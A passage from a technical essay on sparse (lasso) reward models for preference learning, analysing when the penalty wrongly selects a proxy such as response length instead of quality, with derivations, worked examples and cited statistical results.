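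Training all layers on rm-static produced a smaller gain. It was estimated at 0.9% for both Llama-3.2-1B and the much smaller Pythia-70M, using a curve fitted across penalty levels. At the best penalty level, Pythia's accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.8% and Llama's from 66.8% to 67.7%. Choosing the best of 13 levels by test accuracy exaggerates such gains somewhat, although the penalised models did better over a wide range of levels. These results don't test the theory directly, since it assumes fixed features.

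### Why fit a sparse reward separately

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a statistical reason to fit a sparse reward model before training a policy, rather than use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. The best next token depends on the reward and on how good the likely continuations are. DPO therefore has to learn a mixture of the reward and the original language model's behaviour, which can depend on many features even if the reward depends on only a few.

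They prove the difference for a task with two-token responses. A reward model restricted to the best $k$ features reaches an error of order $k\log d/n$, while no DPO estimator can do better than order $d/n$ once $n$ is at least roughly $d^2$. In the simplest linear model, where the same weights define both the reward and the policy, there is no difference.

The advantage is less secure for the lasso, because the proof uses the slow rate. With $d = 100$, $k = 5$ and $n = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, the limit for DPO is $d/n = 0.01$, the slow lasso rate is 0.048 and the fast rate is 0.0023. The slow rate is below $d/n$ only when $n$ is less than $d^2/(k\log d)$, but the limit for DPO applies only to larger datasets. The lasso therefore has a proven advantage only where the fast rate applies.

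Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs and found that separate reward learning outperformed DPO's implied reward as data became scarcer. Their reward model had an ordinary linear head, so the result supports learning a reward separately but doesn't test sparsity. They cite the work by Yao and colleagues, in which 4.2–7.5% of weights stayed nonzero, as evidence that real rewards are sparse. But the lasso produces zeros whether or not the true reward is sparse, and the share of nonzero weights rose by about two-thirds when the data quadrupled.

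### The correlation limit behind the fast rate

The fast rate requires that different sets of weights produce noticeably different scores. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix whose entries are the average products of pairs of feature differences. If the weights change by a vector $v$, the score gaps change by an average squared amount of $v^\top \Sigma v$. The restricted eigenvalue condition requires

$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma v}{\|v\|_2^2} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

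for every non-zero $v$ concentrated on a few features. "Concentrated" means that for some set of at most $k$ features, the absolute entries of $v$ outside the set add up to no more than three times those inside it.

This already limits the correlation between any two features. Take two standardised features with a positive correlation $\rho$, and let $v$ be $+1$ on one and $-1$ on the other. With the first feature as the set, the entries inside and outside both add up to 1, so $v$ qualifies. Then

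$$\frac{v^\top \Sigma v}{\|v\|_2^2} = \frac{1 + 1 - 2\rho}{2} = 1 - \rho$$

The condition therefore requires $\rho \le 0.5$. For a negative correlation, using $+1$ on both features gives the same limit on its absolute value. The correlations of 0.6 in the cause B example exceed this limit.

With 2,048 coordinates, about 2.1 million pairs of features must meet the limit. A computer can check them all quickly, and one correlation above 0.5 rules out the condition. Passing the check doesn't guarantee the condition, however. If length has a correlation of $\rho$ with each of $m$ relevant attributes that are uncorrelated with each other, the smallest ratio is $1 - \rho\sqrt{m}$. For three attributes and correlations of 0.4, this is 0.31, although no pair breaks the limit.

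Yao and colleagues also give a stricter condition, called incoherence, that is easier to check. It requires every correlation to be at most $1/(32k)$, which is about 0.00035 when $k = 90$. Real data will not meet it, because even unrelated features would typically show correlations of around 0.035 in a sample of 800 pairs.

### Accurate scores from the wrong features

When the fast rate applies, it also bounds the error in the weights, so with enough data the lasso can't drop a quality attribute that has a large true weight. But it can still keep length. Suppose labels depend on nine uncorrelated quality attributes, each with a true weight of 1, and length has a correlation of 0.15 with each. The smallest ratio is 0.55, so the restricted eigenvalue condition holds. Yet in the simplified squared-error version used for cause B, adding weight to length initially improves the fit at a rate of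 $9 \times 0.15 = 1.35$, compared with 1 for each attribute.

For $\lambda$ between about 0.94 and 1.35, the lasso selects only length. Below that, the nine attributes enter, but length keeps a weight of about $0.44\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, length has a weight of 0.04 and each attribute has a weight of 0.89. The scores are nearly right, but the selected features still include length, which people don't care about. Ruling this out requires a different assumption, the irrepresentable condition, which limits how strongly irrelevant features correlate with relevant ones.

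If the fast-rate condition fails, the remaining guarantee covers only the score gaps on the pairs in the data. Suppose only accuracy matters, with a weight of 1, but an estimator puts that weight on length. If accuracy and length are standardised and have a correlation of 0.95, the average squared error in the score gaps is $2(1 - 0.95) = 0.1$, compared with 1 for a model that scores every response the same. The estimator keeps almost all of the predictive value even though it selected the wrong feature. If a policy then learns to pad its answers and the correlation falls to zero, the error rises to 2, which is worse than having no reward model.

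Accuracy on held-out preference pairs also can't show whether an estimator has kept a surface feature in place of quality. In the sample pair from rm-static that Yao and colleagues print, the chosen answer has 40 words and the rejected one has 9, so a rule that always picks the longer answer gets it right. Their simulations don't address the problem either, because they generate the features independently, so no feature serves as a surface proxy for quality.

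SparseRM shows that accuracy can depend little on which features a method selects. With Gemma-2-9B, its chosen directions gave accuracies of 94.4%, 90.2% and 93.6% on three datasets covering safety and truthfulness, while random directions gave 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%. Features mattered more in SARM, where replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 73.6 to 68.4. But changing the number of active features from 48 to 240 in a smaller version of SARM moved the score by less than one point, so accuracy gives little guidance on how many to allow.

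Even features that separate good responses from bad ones may be tracking form. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts. The features they selected separated the two groups cleanly. But a classifier using only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer ranked a high-reward text above a low-reward one about 70% of the time, and length alone did so 60% of the time. The study is small, and a missing final answer can be a real fault, so this signal isn't purely a surface proxy. Still, developers can use such a classifier as a simple baseline, checking how much of an autoencoder feature's predictive power remains after accounting for length and format before they trust it as a measure of quality.

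Liu, Li and colleagues provide the best evidence here that sparse selection helps in practice. They compared SparseRM with a reward model trained on all the activations. The full model was equally or slightly more accurate on held-out pairs, but when they used each model to filter a policy's training data, the policies trained with SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher. They attribute this to features that remain stable when the policy's responses differ from the training data. The safety test set had 1,000 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points and the difference could be due to chance. The tests covered safety and truthfulness and did not measure whether the policies' answers had become longer.

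## Checking whether the penalty can tell quality from its proxy

Held-out accuracy can't show whether the lasso has kept length in place of quality, but the correlations between features can show when this is likely. Statisticians have worked out how strongly an irrelevant feature can correlate with the relevant ones before the lasso keeps it. Their result applies when cause B acts alone, meaning that annotators judge only on quality and the feature list includes an exact measure of every attribute they care about. It doesn't cover noisy or missing measures of quality.

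### Deriving the condition

The algebra is shortest with unlimited data, standardised features and half the mean squared error in place of the logistic loss. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, which are non-zero only for the quality attributes, and let $w$ be the fitted weights. The residual is the true score gap between two responses minus the fitted one. The average product of feature $j$ with the residual is

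$$c_j = \big(\Sigma\,(w^* - w)\big)_j$$

where $\Sigma$ is again the matrix of average products of feature differences. This $c_j$ is also the rate at which the fit improves as the weight on feature $j$ rises. At the lasso's solution, no small change in any weight can reduce the sum of the error and the penalty, so

$$c_j = \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j) \ \text{ if } w_j \neq 0, \qquad |c_j| \le \lambda \ \text{ if } w_j = 0$$

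Under the lasso's optimality conditions, if a feature has a non-zero weight, the gain from giving it a little more weight exactly matches the extra penalty. If a feature has zero weight, the gain from giving it a small weight is no larger than the penalty.

Now suppose the lasso has found the right support. Let $S$ be the set of quality attributes and let $s$ list the signs of their true weights, $+1$ for attributes people like and $-1$ for those they dislike. Solving the first condition for the attributes in $S$ gives

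$$w_S = w^*_S - \lambda\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}s$$

where $\Sigma_{SS}$ holds the correlations among the quality attributes. The penalty has shrunk their weights, so some quality is left over in the residual. Length correlates with this leftover quality. With $\Sigma_{LS}$ for the correlations between length and the quality attributes, the rate for length is

$$c_L = \Sigma_{LS}\,(w^*_S - w_S) = \lambda\,\Sigma_{LS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}s$$

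The weight on length stays at zero only if $|c_L| \le \lambda$. Dividing both sides by $\lambda$ leaves

$$\big|\,\Sigma_{LS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,s\,\big| \le 1$$

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, call this the irrepresentable condition. The weak version requires the left-hand side to be below 1 for every irrelevant feature, and the strong version requires it to be below 1 by a fixed margin $\eta$. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, independently derived an equivalent condition, which they called neighbourhood stability.

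The entries of $\Sigma_{LS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of length from the quality attributes. Multiplying them by the signs and adding the products gives the predicted change in length when every quality attribute improves by one unit. If length is predicted to increase by more than one unit, the lasso gives it a weight.

Because $\lambda$ cancels, changing it cannot fix a violation. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes length more but also leaves more of the quality signal in the residual, which length can then help fit. Zhao and Yu prove that, with a fixed set of features and growing data, the strong condition is enough for the lasso to find the right support. The weak condition is necessary even if one can pick the best $\lambda$ after seeing the data.

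The signs of the true weights can determine whether the lasso selects an irrelevant feature. In one of their examples, an irrelevant feature equals two-thirds of each of two relevant features plus some noise. With true weights of 2 and 3, the condition's value is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33, and the lasso selects the irrelevant feature first and never drops it. With true weights of −2 and 3, the value is zero and the lasso can leave it out. The same could happen with length. If longer answers contain more accurate statements and more jargon, and people like accuracy but dislike jargon, the two effects cancel and length is a poor substitute for what people want.

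### One quality attribute or several

A proxy for a single quality attribute meets the condition unless the two always move together. For example, the best prediction of length from accuracy alone has one coefficient, the correlation between them, and the condition requires only that this be below 1. A correlation of 0.95 is low enough, but the margin is then small and the lasso needs much more data.

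Meinshausen and Bühlmann extend this to a proxy linked to quality through only one attribute. Suppose longer answers tend to be more complete, and more complete answers tend to be more accurate. Suppose also that length is unrelated to accuracy among equally complete answers. Length then correlates with both attributes, but only completeness has a coefficient in the prediction, and that coefficient is again a correlation below 1.

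The condition can fail when length carries separate information about several attributes. If length has a correlation of $\rho$ with each of $m$ uncorrelated attributes that people like, the condition's value is $m\rho$, so $\rho$ must be below $1/m$. *Constraints and Conditions* (Gauraha and Parui, 2016) works through the case of four attributes, where the limit is 0.25. Length becomes an exact combination of the attributes only when $\rho$ reaches $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.5 for four attributes. Between 0.25 and 0.5, plain regression with enough data gives length a weight of zero, while the lasso gives it a positive weight.

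Quality attributes are rarely uncorrelated in practice, and this usually helps. If each pair of attributes has a correlation of $c$, the value becomes

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)c}$$

With three attributes and $\rho = 0.4$, the value is 1.2 when $c = 0$, 0.86 when $c = 0.2$ and 2 when $c = -0.2$. Positively correlated attributes partly stand in for one another, so length adds less, while negatively correlated attributes make the lasso more likely to select length. A developer therefore can't judge the risk from the attributes' correlations with length alone.

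### Three attributes and length

Suppose the reward is the sum of accuracy, completeness and clarity, each with a true weight of 1. These three attributes are uncorrelated with each other, every feature has a variance of 1, and length has a correlation of 0.4 with each of them. The condition's value is then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is above the limit.

The review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes the order in which features enter the model as $\lambda$ falls from a high value. The feature most correlated with the response enters first. Its weight grows until another feature is equally correlated with the residual, and then that feature enters too.

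Here the starting rates are 1 for each attribute and 1.2 for length, so length enters first, at $\lambda = 1.2$. While length is the only feature with a nonzero weight, that weight is $1.2 - \lambda$. The rate for each attribute is then $1 - 0.4(1.2 - \lambda)$, and all three attributes enter when this equals $\lambda$, at $\lambda = 0.867$. For smaller $\lambda$, the optimality conditions give length a weight of $0.385\lambda$ and each attribute a weight of $1 - 1.154\lambda$.

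| λ | Weight on length | Weight on each attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.867 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

In *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013), Javanmard and Montanari give the general formula for this kind of example. Once the attributes have entered, the weight on the proxy is

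$$\frac{m\rho - 1}{1 - m\rho^2}\,\lambda$$

For the cause B example, with two attributes and correlations of 0.6, this is $0.71\lambda$. They also prove that, when $\rho$ exceeds $1/m$ and the features follow a normal distribution, the lasso finds the right support and signs at most half the time, whatever the penalty level or amount of data.

It is reasonable for length to enter first, because it explains 48% of the variation in reward on its own, while any single attribute explains 33%. But the best pair of features excludes length, since any two attributes explain 67% and length with one attribute explains 59%. The lasso still keeps length at every $\lambda$ below 1.2.

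### Selected or heavily weighted

An estimator can wrongly select a feature without giving it much weight. At $\lambda = 0.1$, it selects length, so someone who reads the selected features as a list of what people value will wrongly conclude that they value length. But the scores are nearly right, because one standard deviation of extra length raises the score only as much as 0.04 standard deviations of extra accuracy.

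At $\lambda = 1$ the weight on length is just 0.20, but every other weight is zero, so the score rewards only length, and a policy trained on it gets no reward for accuracy. A weight's size relative to the others matters more than its absolute size, because rescaling a reward does not change which responses it ranks higher.

Even a small relative weight on length can matter if padding is easy. If a typical difference in length is 100 words, a policy that adds 1,000 words gains 0.38 points at $\lambda = 0.1$, as much as it would from raising accuracy by 0.43 standard deviations. Adding words may be much easier than improving accuracy. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.01 cuts the gain to 0.04 points, though length still has a nonzero weight.

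### The condition for preference pairs

With the logistic loss, the optimality conditions keep their form, and the rate for feature $j$ becomes

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - p_i)\,\Delta_{ij}$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the chosen-minus-rejected difference and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed choice. When all weights are zero, every $p_i$ is 0.5, and the rate is half the average difference, as before.

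Ravikumar, Wainwright and Lafferty (2010), in *High-dimensional Ising model selection using ℓ1-regularized logistic regression*, derived the matching condition while studying networks of two-valued variables, such as the votes of politicians. It replaces $\Sigma$ with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the data reveal about the weights:

$$Q = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top\big], \qquad \big|\,Q_{LS}\,Q_{SS}^{-1}\,s\,\big| < 1$$

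Each pair counts $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a given response in the pair wins under the true weights. (They write $4p(1-p)$ because of how they code the labels, but the 4 cancels.) A pair of equally good responses counts 0.25. A pair with a score gap of 2 counts 0.105, and one with a gap of 4 counts 0.018, or 7% as much as an even pair. Pairs with large gaps count for little because their labels are nearly certain in advance.

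Weighting pairs by their differences in accuracy, completeness and clarity leaves the coefficients unchanged if the expected difference in length is a linear function of those differences. Length then rises with quality at the same rate in close and lopsided pairs, and the value in the example stays at 1.2.

But the rate may well vary between lopsided and close pairs. If many lopsided pairs compare a full answer with a one-line refusal, length would follow quality closely in those pairs and perhaps hardly at all in close ones, and the unweighted correlations would overstate the risk. They would understate it if length mattered most among close pairs, for example because annotators compared two good answers that differed mainly in how much they covered.

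The logistic condition applies when $\lambda$ is small enough for the fitted weights to be close to the true ones. At high penalties, the average differences still determine which feature enters the model first.

### Weak attributes and small samples

The irrepresentable condition only keeps irrelevant features out. As Gauraha and Parui point out, keeping the relevant ones in requires a minimum-signal condition as well, meaning that no true weight is too close to zero. The formula for the shrunken weights shows why. Attribute $j$ keeps a weight of the right sign only if

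$$|w^*_j| > \lambda\,\big|(\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}s)_j\big|$$

When attributes are uncorrelated, the penalty keeps only those whose true weight exceeds $\lambda$. If accuracy has a true weight of 1 and clarity has a true weight of 0.08, a penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ drops clarity, even if the feature list contains no proxy.

Developers can't avoid this by making $\lambda$ tiny, because real labels contain noise. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, its average product with an irrelevant feature over $n$ pairs is typically around $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Among $d$ such features, the largest is around $\sigma\sqrt{2\log d/n}$, and $\lambda$ has to exceed this to keep them all out. With $\sigma = 1$ and 3,200 pairs, that is 0.04 for 13 features and 0.07 for 2,048. A penalty this large also removes attributes whose true weights are smaller than $\lambda$. According to Javanmard and Montanari, Wainwright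 (2009) proved that the lasso can find weights of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log d/n}$ under suitable conditions, while no method can reliably detect weights much smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

A narrow margin also increases the data needed. Javanmard and Montanari's guarantee requires $\lambda$ to grow in proportion to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the distance between the condition's value and 1. If length has a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, $\eta$ is 0.05, and the $\lambda$ of 0.04 becomes 0.8. The guarantee then covers accuracy only if its true weight is above 0.8, and restoring the original threshold would take 400 times as many pairs. The guarantee is conservative, but a lasso that would separate accuracy from length with enough data may still fail on any dataset a developer can afford.

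Small samples also produce correlations by chance. Fan and Lv (2009), in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space*, simulated 1,000 and 10,000 independent features with 50 observations and found that some were highly correlated in the sample. A few irrelevant features together could then closely approximate a relevant one.

Chance correlations can also break the irrepresentable condition. Suppose 90 of 2,048 independent features matter, roughly the number that Yao and colleagues' lasso selected, and there are 800 pairs. Each irrelevant feature has small chance correlations with the 90, and the condition adds them up. The absolute total is typically about 0.36, but the largest among the nearly 2,000 irrelevant features is around 1.25, above the condition's limit of 1. The lasso would therefore select some irrelevant features even though none of them has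 a real connection to quality. With 3,200 pairs and the same 90 relevant features, the largest total falls to about 0.6.

Theorems differ a good deal on how many pairs are required. For squared loss and independent normal features, Wainwright's result requires on the order of $k\log d$ pairs, where $k$ is the number of relevant features. For logistic regression, the result of Ravikumar and colleagues requires on the order of $k^3\log d$, or $k^2\log d$ if the sample itself meets the condition. With $k = 90$ and $d = 2{,}048$, and ignoring constants, that is about 700 pairs for squared loss and 5.6 million or 62,000 for logistic regression. The logistic figures are sufficient amounts, so the lasso may need far fewer pairs, but the theorem gives no assurance for preference datasets of ordinary size.

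Most developers choose the $\lambda$ that best predicts held-out labels, which makes the estimator more likely to keep irrelevant features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann studied a simple case in which one feature matters and all the others are independent of it and of each other, so the irrepresentable condition holds with the widest possible margin. Even there, as the number of features and the amount of data grow, the best $\lambda$ for prediction almost always selects the wrong set of features. Accurate prediction requires a $\lambda$ small enough to shrink the true weight very little, but such a small $\lambda$ also lets in irrelevant features. Finding the relevant features therefore requires a larger $\lambda$ than predicting accurately.

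A large $\lambda$ is also risky when the condition fails. In the three-attribute example, raising $\lambda$ above 0.867 leaves length as the only feature.

### What survives when the condition fails

Meinshausen and Yu (2009), in *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data*, asked what the lasso still gets right when the irrepresentable condition fails. They replaced the condition with a weaker one, roughly that no moderately small set of features is close to collinear. If this holds with fixed limits, the total squared error in the weights is at most of the order of $\sigma^2 k\log d/n$. This matches the fast rate, so the lasso again keeps every attribute with a large enough true weight. It also selects some irrelevant features, but their weights are small and the total number selected stays of the order of $k$. In the three-attribute example, the total squared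 error falls from 0.04 at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 0.0004 at $\lambda = 0.01$. More data allows a smaller $\lambda$, so the error shrinks towards zero even though the lasso still selects length.

This suggests a simple repair of setting small weights to zero after fitting. Meinshausen and Yu prove that such thresholding recovers the right support if the true weights are large enough compared with the cutoff. In the example at $\lambda = 0.1$, any cutoff between 0.04 and 0.88 removes length and keeps the three attributes. Thresholding fails if $\lambda$ is above 0.65, because length then has a larger weight than any attribute.

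Refitting the selected features without the penalty separates quality from its proxy over a wider range of correlations than the lasso alone. Javanmard and Montanari's version, the Gauss-Lasso, fits the lasso, refits the selected features by ordinary least squares, and keeps the $k$ features with the largest refitted weights. With unlimited data, refitting the four features in the example gives each attribute a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0, for any $\lambda$ below 0.867. Their theorem for $m$ uncorrelated attributes covers correlations with the proxy almost up to $1/\sqrt{m}$. For three attributes, this limit is 0.58, compared with 0.33 for the lasso alone.

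Refitting can make the estimate worse if $\lambda$ is too high. At $\lambda = 1$ the lasso selects only length, with a weight of 0.20, and refitting raises this to 1.2 because it removes the penalty that kept the weight small. Before refitting, a developer should therefore lower $\lambda$ until the support includes the quality attributes, even if it also includes several features that look irrelevant.

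Javanmard and Montanari tested their method on crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with 106 usable predictors. They treated the 13 predictors with the largest weights in a regression on all the data as the true support, then fitted random samples of 85 communities. With $\lambda = 0.08$, the lasso found 4 of the 13 and added 4 others. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it found 10 and added 8 others. After refitting with $\lambda$ at 0.02 or below, a visible gap separated large weights, which mostly belonged to the 13, from small ones, which mostly did not. This is one dataset, and the true support was an estimate, but developers could run the same test on a large preference dataset.

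The Gauss-Lasso requires the value of $k$, and refitted weights can mislead when two selected features are nearly duplicates. Hesterberg and colleagues show this with data on 442 diabetes patients, in which two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.90. As the penalty falls, the weights on these two measurements grow quickly in opposite directions, and their effects largely cancel. The same could happen with word count and character count in a reward model, so a developer should include only one of them.

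Thresholding can also work without the lasso. Zhao and Yu found that, with large samples, removing the small weights from an ordinary regression selected features as well as the lasso did. The lasso was better only with small samples. Developers who use plain logistic regression for a short list of named attributes can therefore shorten the list further with a cutoff.

### Running the check

A developer who still wants the lasso can compute the condition's value from the preference pairs:

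1. Standardise the feature differences and write down the attributes that people are assumed to care about, with the expected sign of each.
2. Fit a plain logistic regression to those attributes alone, and use its predicted probabilities to give each pair a weight of $p(1-p)$.
3. For each remaining feature, run a weighted regression of its differences on those of the assumed attributes, without an intercept.
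4. Multiply each coefficient by the expected sign of its attribute and add up the results. If the signs are uncertain, add up the absolute values, which gives the worst case.
5. Repeat on random resamples of the pairs to see how much the total varies.

The order of the responses in a pair doesn't matter, because reversing it changes the sign of every difference in that pair and leaves their products unchanged.

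A simulation by Zhao and Yu helps interpret the totals. They generated 100 sets of 32 correlated features, with 5 that mattered in each set, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each set with very little noise. When the largest total was below 0.8, some penalty level selected exactly the right features, with the right signs, in almost every run. When it was above 1.3, this almost never happened. The success rate fell most steeply around 1. Noisy preference labels would probably require a wider margin below 1.

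In their simulations of random correlation matrices, the condition held for 45% of matrices when 4 of 16 features mattered, 19.5% when 32 of 256 mattered, and none of the 1,000 matrices when 64 of 256 mattered. Real features aren't random, but these results suggest a developer shouldn't assume the condition holds without checking.

The main difficulty is in the first step, because nobody knows the true support, which is what the lasso is meant to find. Meinshausen and Yu accept that the condition may be hard to verify in practice. Zhao and Yu give a test that requires knowing only the number of relevant features, $k$. The condition holds if every correlation between two features is below $1/(2k-1)$. For three relevant features the limit is 0.2, and for 90 it is 0.0056, which real data would not meet.

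Thirteen named features have only 8,192 possible supports, so a computer can check them all and list those for which the estimator would wrongly keep length. This check is impossible with 2,048 unnamed activations.

A wrong assumption can make the check pass when it should fail. Suppose a developer in the three-attribute example assumes that people care about accuracy and completeness but forgets clarity. The total for length is then 0.8 and the total for clarity is zero, so both look safe. But the labels also depend on clarity, so the correct total for length is 1.2 and the lasso will select length.

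## When quality is poorly measured or annotators reward the proxy

The irrepresentable condition covers only cause B. If the quality measure is noisy (cause C) or annotators reward length itself (cause A), length gets a non-zero weight even with unlimited data and no penalty.

### A noisy grade and an exact word count

Suppose the reward is true quality, which has variance 1. The only measure of quality is a grade, which equals true quality plus an independent error, also with variance 1. Length is measured without error and has a correlation of 0.8 with true quality. As before, all features are standardised and the loss is half the mean squared error.

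Length then correlates with the reward at 0.80, and the grade correlates with it at 0.71. Dividing length by 0.8 gives true quality plus an error with variance 0.56, so length is a less noisy measure of quality than the grade.

| λ | Weight on length | Weight on grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.586 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

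When $\lambda$ is between 0.586 and 0.80, the lasso keeps only length, and no value of $\lambda$ makes it keep the grade without length. If the grade were the only feature, its weight would be $0.71 - \lambda$ and the rate for length would be $0.40 + 0.57\lambda$. Length would stay out only if $\lambda$ were at least 0.92, but the grade's weight already reaches zero at 0.71.

The check from the previous section doesn't detect this problem. If a developer assumes the grade is the attribute people care about, the condition's value for length is 0.57, well below the limit of 1.

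As before, the feature most correlated with the reward enters first. Let $R$ be the grade's reliability, meaning the share of its variance that comes from true quality (0.5 here), and let $\rho$ be the correlation between length and true quality. The grade's correlation with the reward is $\sqrt{R}$, so length enters first if $\rho^2 > R$. Without a penalty, the weights are

$$w_{\text{length}} = \frac{\rho\,(1-R)}{1-\rho^2 R}, \qquad w_{\text{grade}} = \frac{\sqrt{R}\,(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2 R}$$

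Length gets the larger weight under the same condition, $\rho^2 > R$. Its weight is zero only if the grade is perfect or length is unrelated to quality.

Noise and the penalty can also combine to favor length. If the reward is the sum of two uncorrelated attributes, each graded with a reliability of 0.5, the estimator selects length first once length's correlation with each attribute exceeds 0.35.

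A high penalty can make the lasso drop length if the grade is the better measure. With $\rho = 0.6$, as in the first example of cause C, the lasso keeps only the grade for $\lambda$ between 0.52 and 0.71. Refitting with the grade alone gives an estimator that ignores length, but it explains 50% of the variation in reward, compared with 61% for both features.

In the main example, the two features together explain 74% of the variation, length alone explains 64% and the grade alone 50%. Selecting features by held-out accuracy would therefore keep length. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove a related result in *Cluster Stability Selection*, that a low-noise proxy for an unobserved cause can predict better than a feature that affects the outcome directly. But length's advantage depends on its correlation with quality. If a policy pads its answers until length is unrelated to quality, the squared error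 of the two-feature estimator rises from 0.26 to 0.96, almost as bad as giving every response the same score, while the error of the grade alone stays at 0.50.

### Correcting for measurement error

Statisticians have studied this problem mostly for genetic data, where laboratory measurements are noisy. Sørensen, Frigessi and Thoresen (2012), in *Measurement Error in Lasso*, prove that as the data grow and the penalty per observation shrinks, the ordinary lasso's weights approach

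$$\Sigma_{WW}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{XX}\,w^*$$

where $\Sigma_{XX}$ holds the covariances of the true features, $\Sigma_{WW}$ those of the measured ones, and $w^*$ the true weights. Ordinary regression has the same limit. In the example, it is 0.59 for length and 0.26 per unstandardised point of the grade, or 0.37 once standardised.

Sørensen and colleagues also work out when the ordinary lasso still selects the right features. Their guarantee requires a version of the irrepresentable condition for the measured features, and it requires that the error in the relevant features leave no effect for the irrelevant ones to pick up. The second requirement is met if relevant and irrelevant features are uncorrelated, which the researchers consider unlikely in most applications, or if the measurement errors have the same pattern of correlations as the true features. Neither is the case when quality is graded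 with error and length is measured exactly. In the example, the leftover effect is 0.40, the constant in the rate for length given earlier.

Measurement error also makes weak attributes harder to keep. The penalty has to exceed the noise from both the measurements and the labels, and a larger penalty raises the smallest weight that the lasso is guaranteed to detect. *MEBoost* (2017), which proposes another selection method for noisy features, concludes from the same analysis that measurement error distorts the selection of irrelevant features more than that of relevant ones.

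A developer who knows how noisy the grade is can correct for the noise. The corrected lasso does this by replacing the measured covariances in the loss with estimates of the true ones. In the example, this reduces the grade's variance from 2 to 1, and the solution without a penalty then has a weight of 1 on the grade and 0 on length. Sørensen and colleagues find that, with enough data, the corrected lasso selects the right features under nearly the same conditions as a lasso with perfect measurements. *CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression* (2015) proves a similar result for another version, assuming that the true features meet the irrepresentable condition. Length would meet that condition here, with a value of 0.8.

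The correction is sensitive to the noise estimate. If the developer assumes an error variance of 0.9 instead of 1, length keeps a weight of 0.17. Length gets a weight of −0.31 if they assume 1.1, and −1 if they assume 1.2, where the grade's weight is 2.25. The developer can estimate the noise by grading each response twice and taking half the variance of the difference between the two grades. This misses any error the two grades share, so it tends to leave some weight on length.

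For preference pairs, the correction also has to work with the logistic loss. Sørensen and colleagues describe a method for this that assumes the errors are additive and normally distributed.

When a grader overrates long answers, the fitted weight on length understates how much the estimator relies on length, because the grade already depends partly on length. If the grade equals true quality plus length plus the same independent error, the fitted weight falls from 0.59 to 0.32, even though the estimator's scores don't change. A small fitted weight is therefore weak evidence that an estimator ignores length, unless the grader ignores it too.

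### The two channels

The noisy-grade example has one quality attribute and one proxy. Moya and colleagues give a general solution for any number of quality attributes and proxies, which they call causal and spurious features. They analyse direct preference optimisation, but show that fitting a linear reward model is a special case of it.

They assume that score gaps are small, so that a straight line can replace the logistic curve. Let $\mu$ hold the average chosen-minus-rejected difference for each feature, and let $\Sigma$ again hold the average products of feature differences. For a reward model without a penalty, the weights solve $\Sigma w = 2\mu$. Splitting the features into causal ($c$) and spurious ($s$) blocks gives

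$$w_s = 2\,\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Big[\big(I + \Sigma_{sc}S^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\big)\mu_s \;-\; \Sigma_{sc}S^{-1}\mu_c\Big], \qquad S = \Sigma_{cc} - \Sigma_{cs}\Sigma_{ss}^{-1}\Sigma_{sc}$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term mean spurious bias. It is non-zero when chosen responses have more of a spurious feature, such as length, on average than rejected ones. They call the second term correlation leakage. It arises when weight that belongs to causal features moves to spurious features correlated with them. Either term is enough to make the spurious weights "generically" non-zero, according to the theorem mentioned earlier.

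Mean bias and leakage have opposite signs when longer responses are both better and chosen more often. Suppose accuracy and length are standardised and have a correlation of 0.6, and chosen responses are on average 0.40 units more accurate and 0.24 units longer. Mean bias then contributes 0.75 to the weight on length and leakage contributes −0.75, so the weight is zero.

### How generic is "generically"

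Solving the same equations in the other order shows when this cancellation happens:

$$w_s = 2\,\big(\Sigma_{ss}-\Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\Sigma_{cs}\big)^{-1}\big(\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c\big)$$

The spurious weight, here the weight on length, is zero exactly when $\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c$. The right-hand side is how much longer chosen responses are expected to be, given how much better they are.

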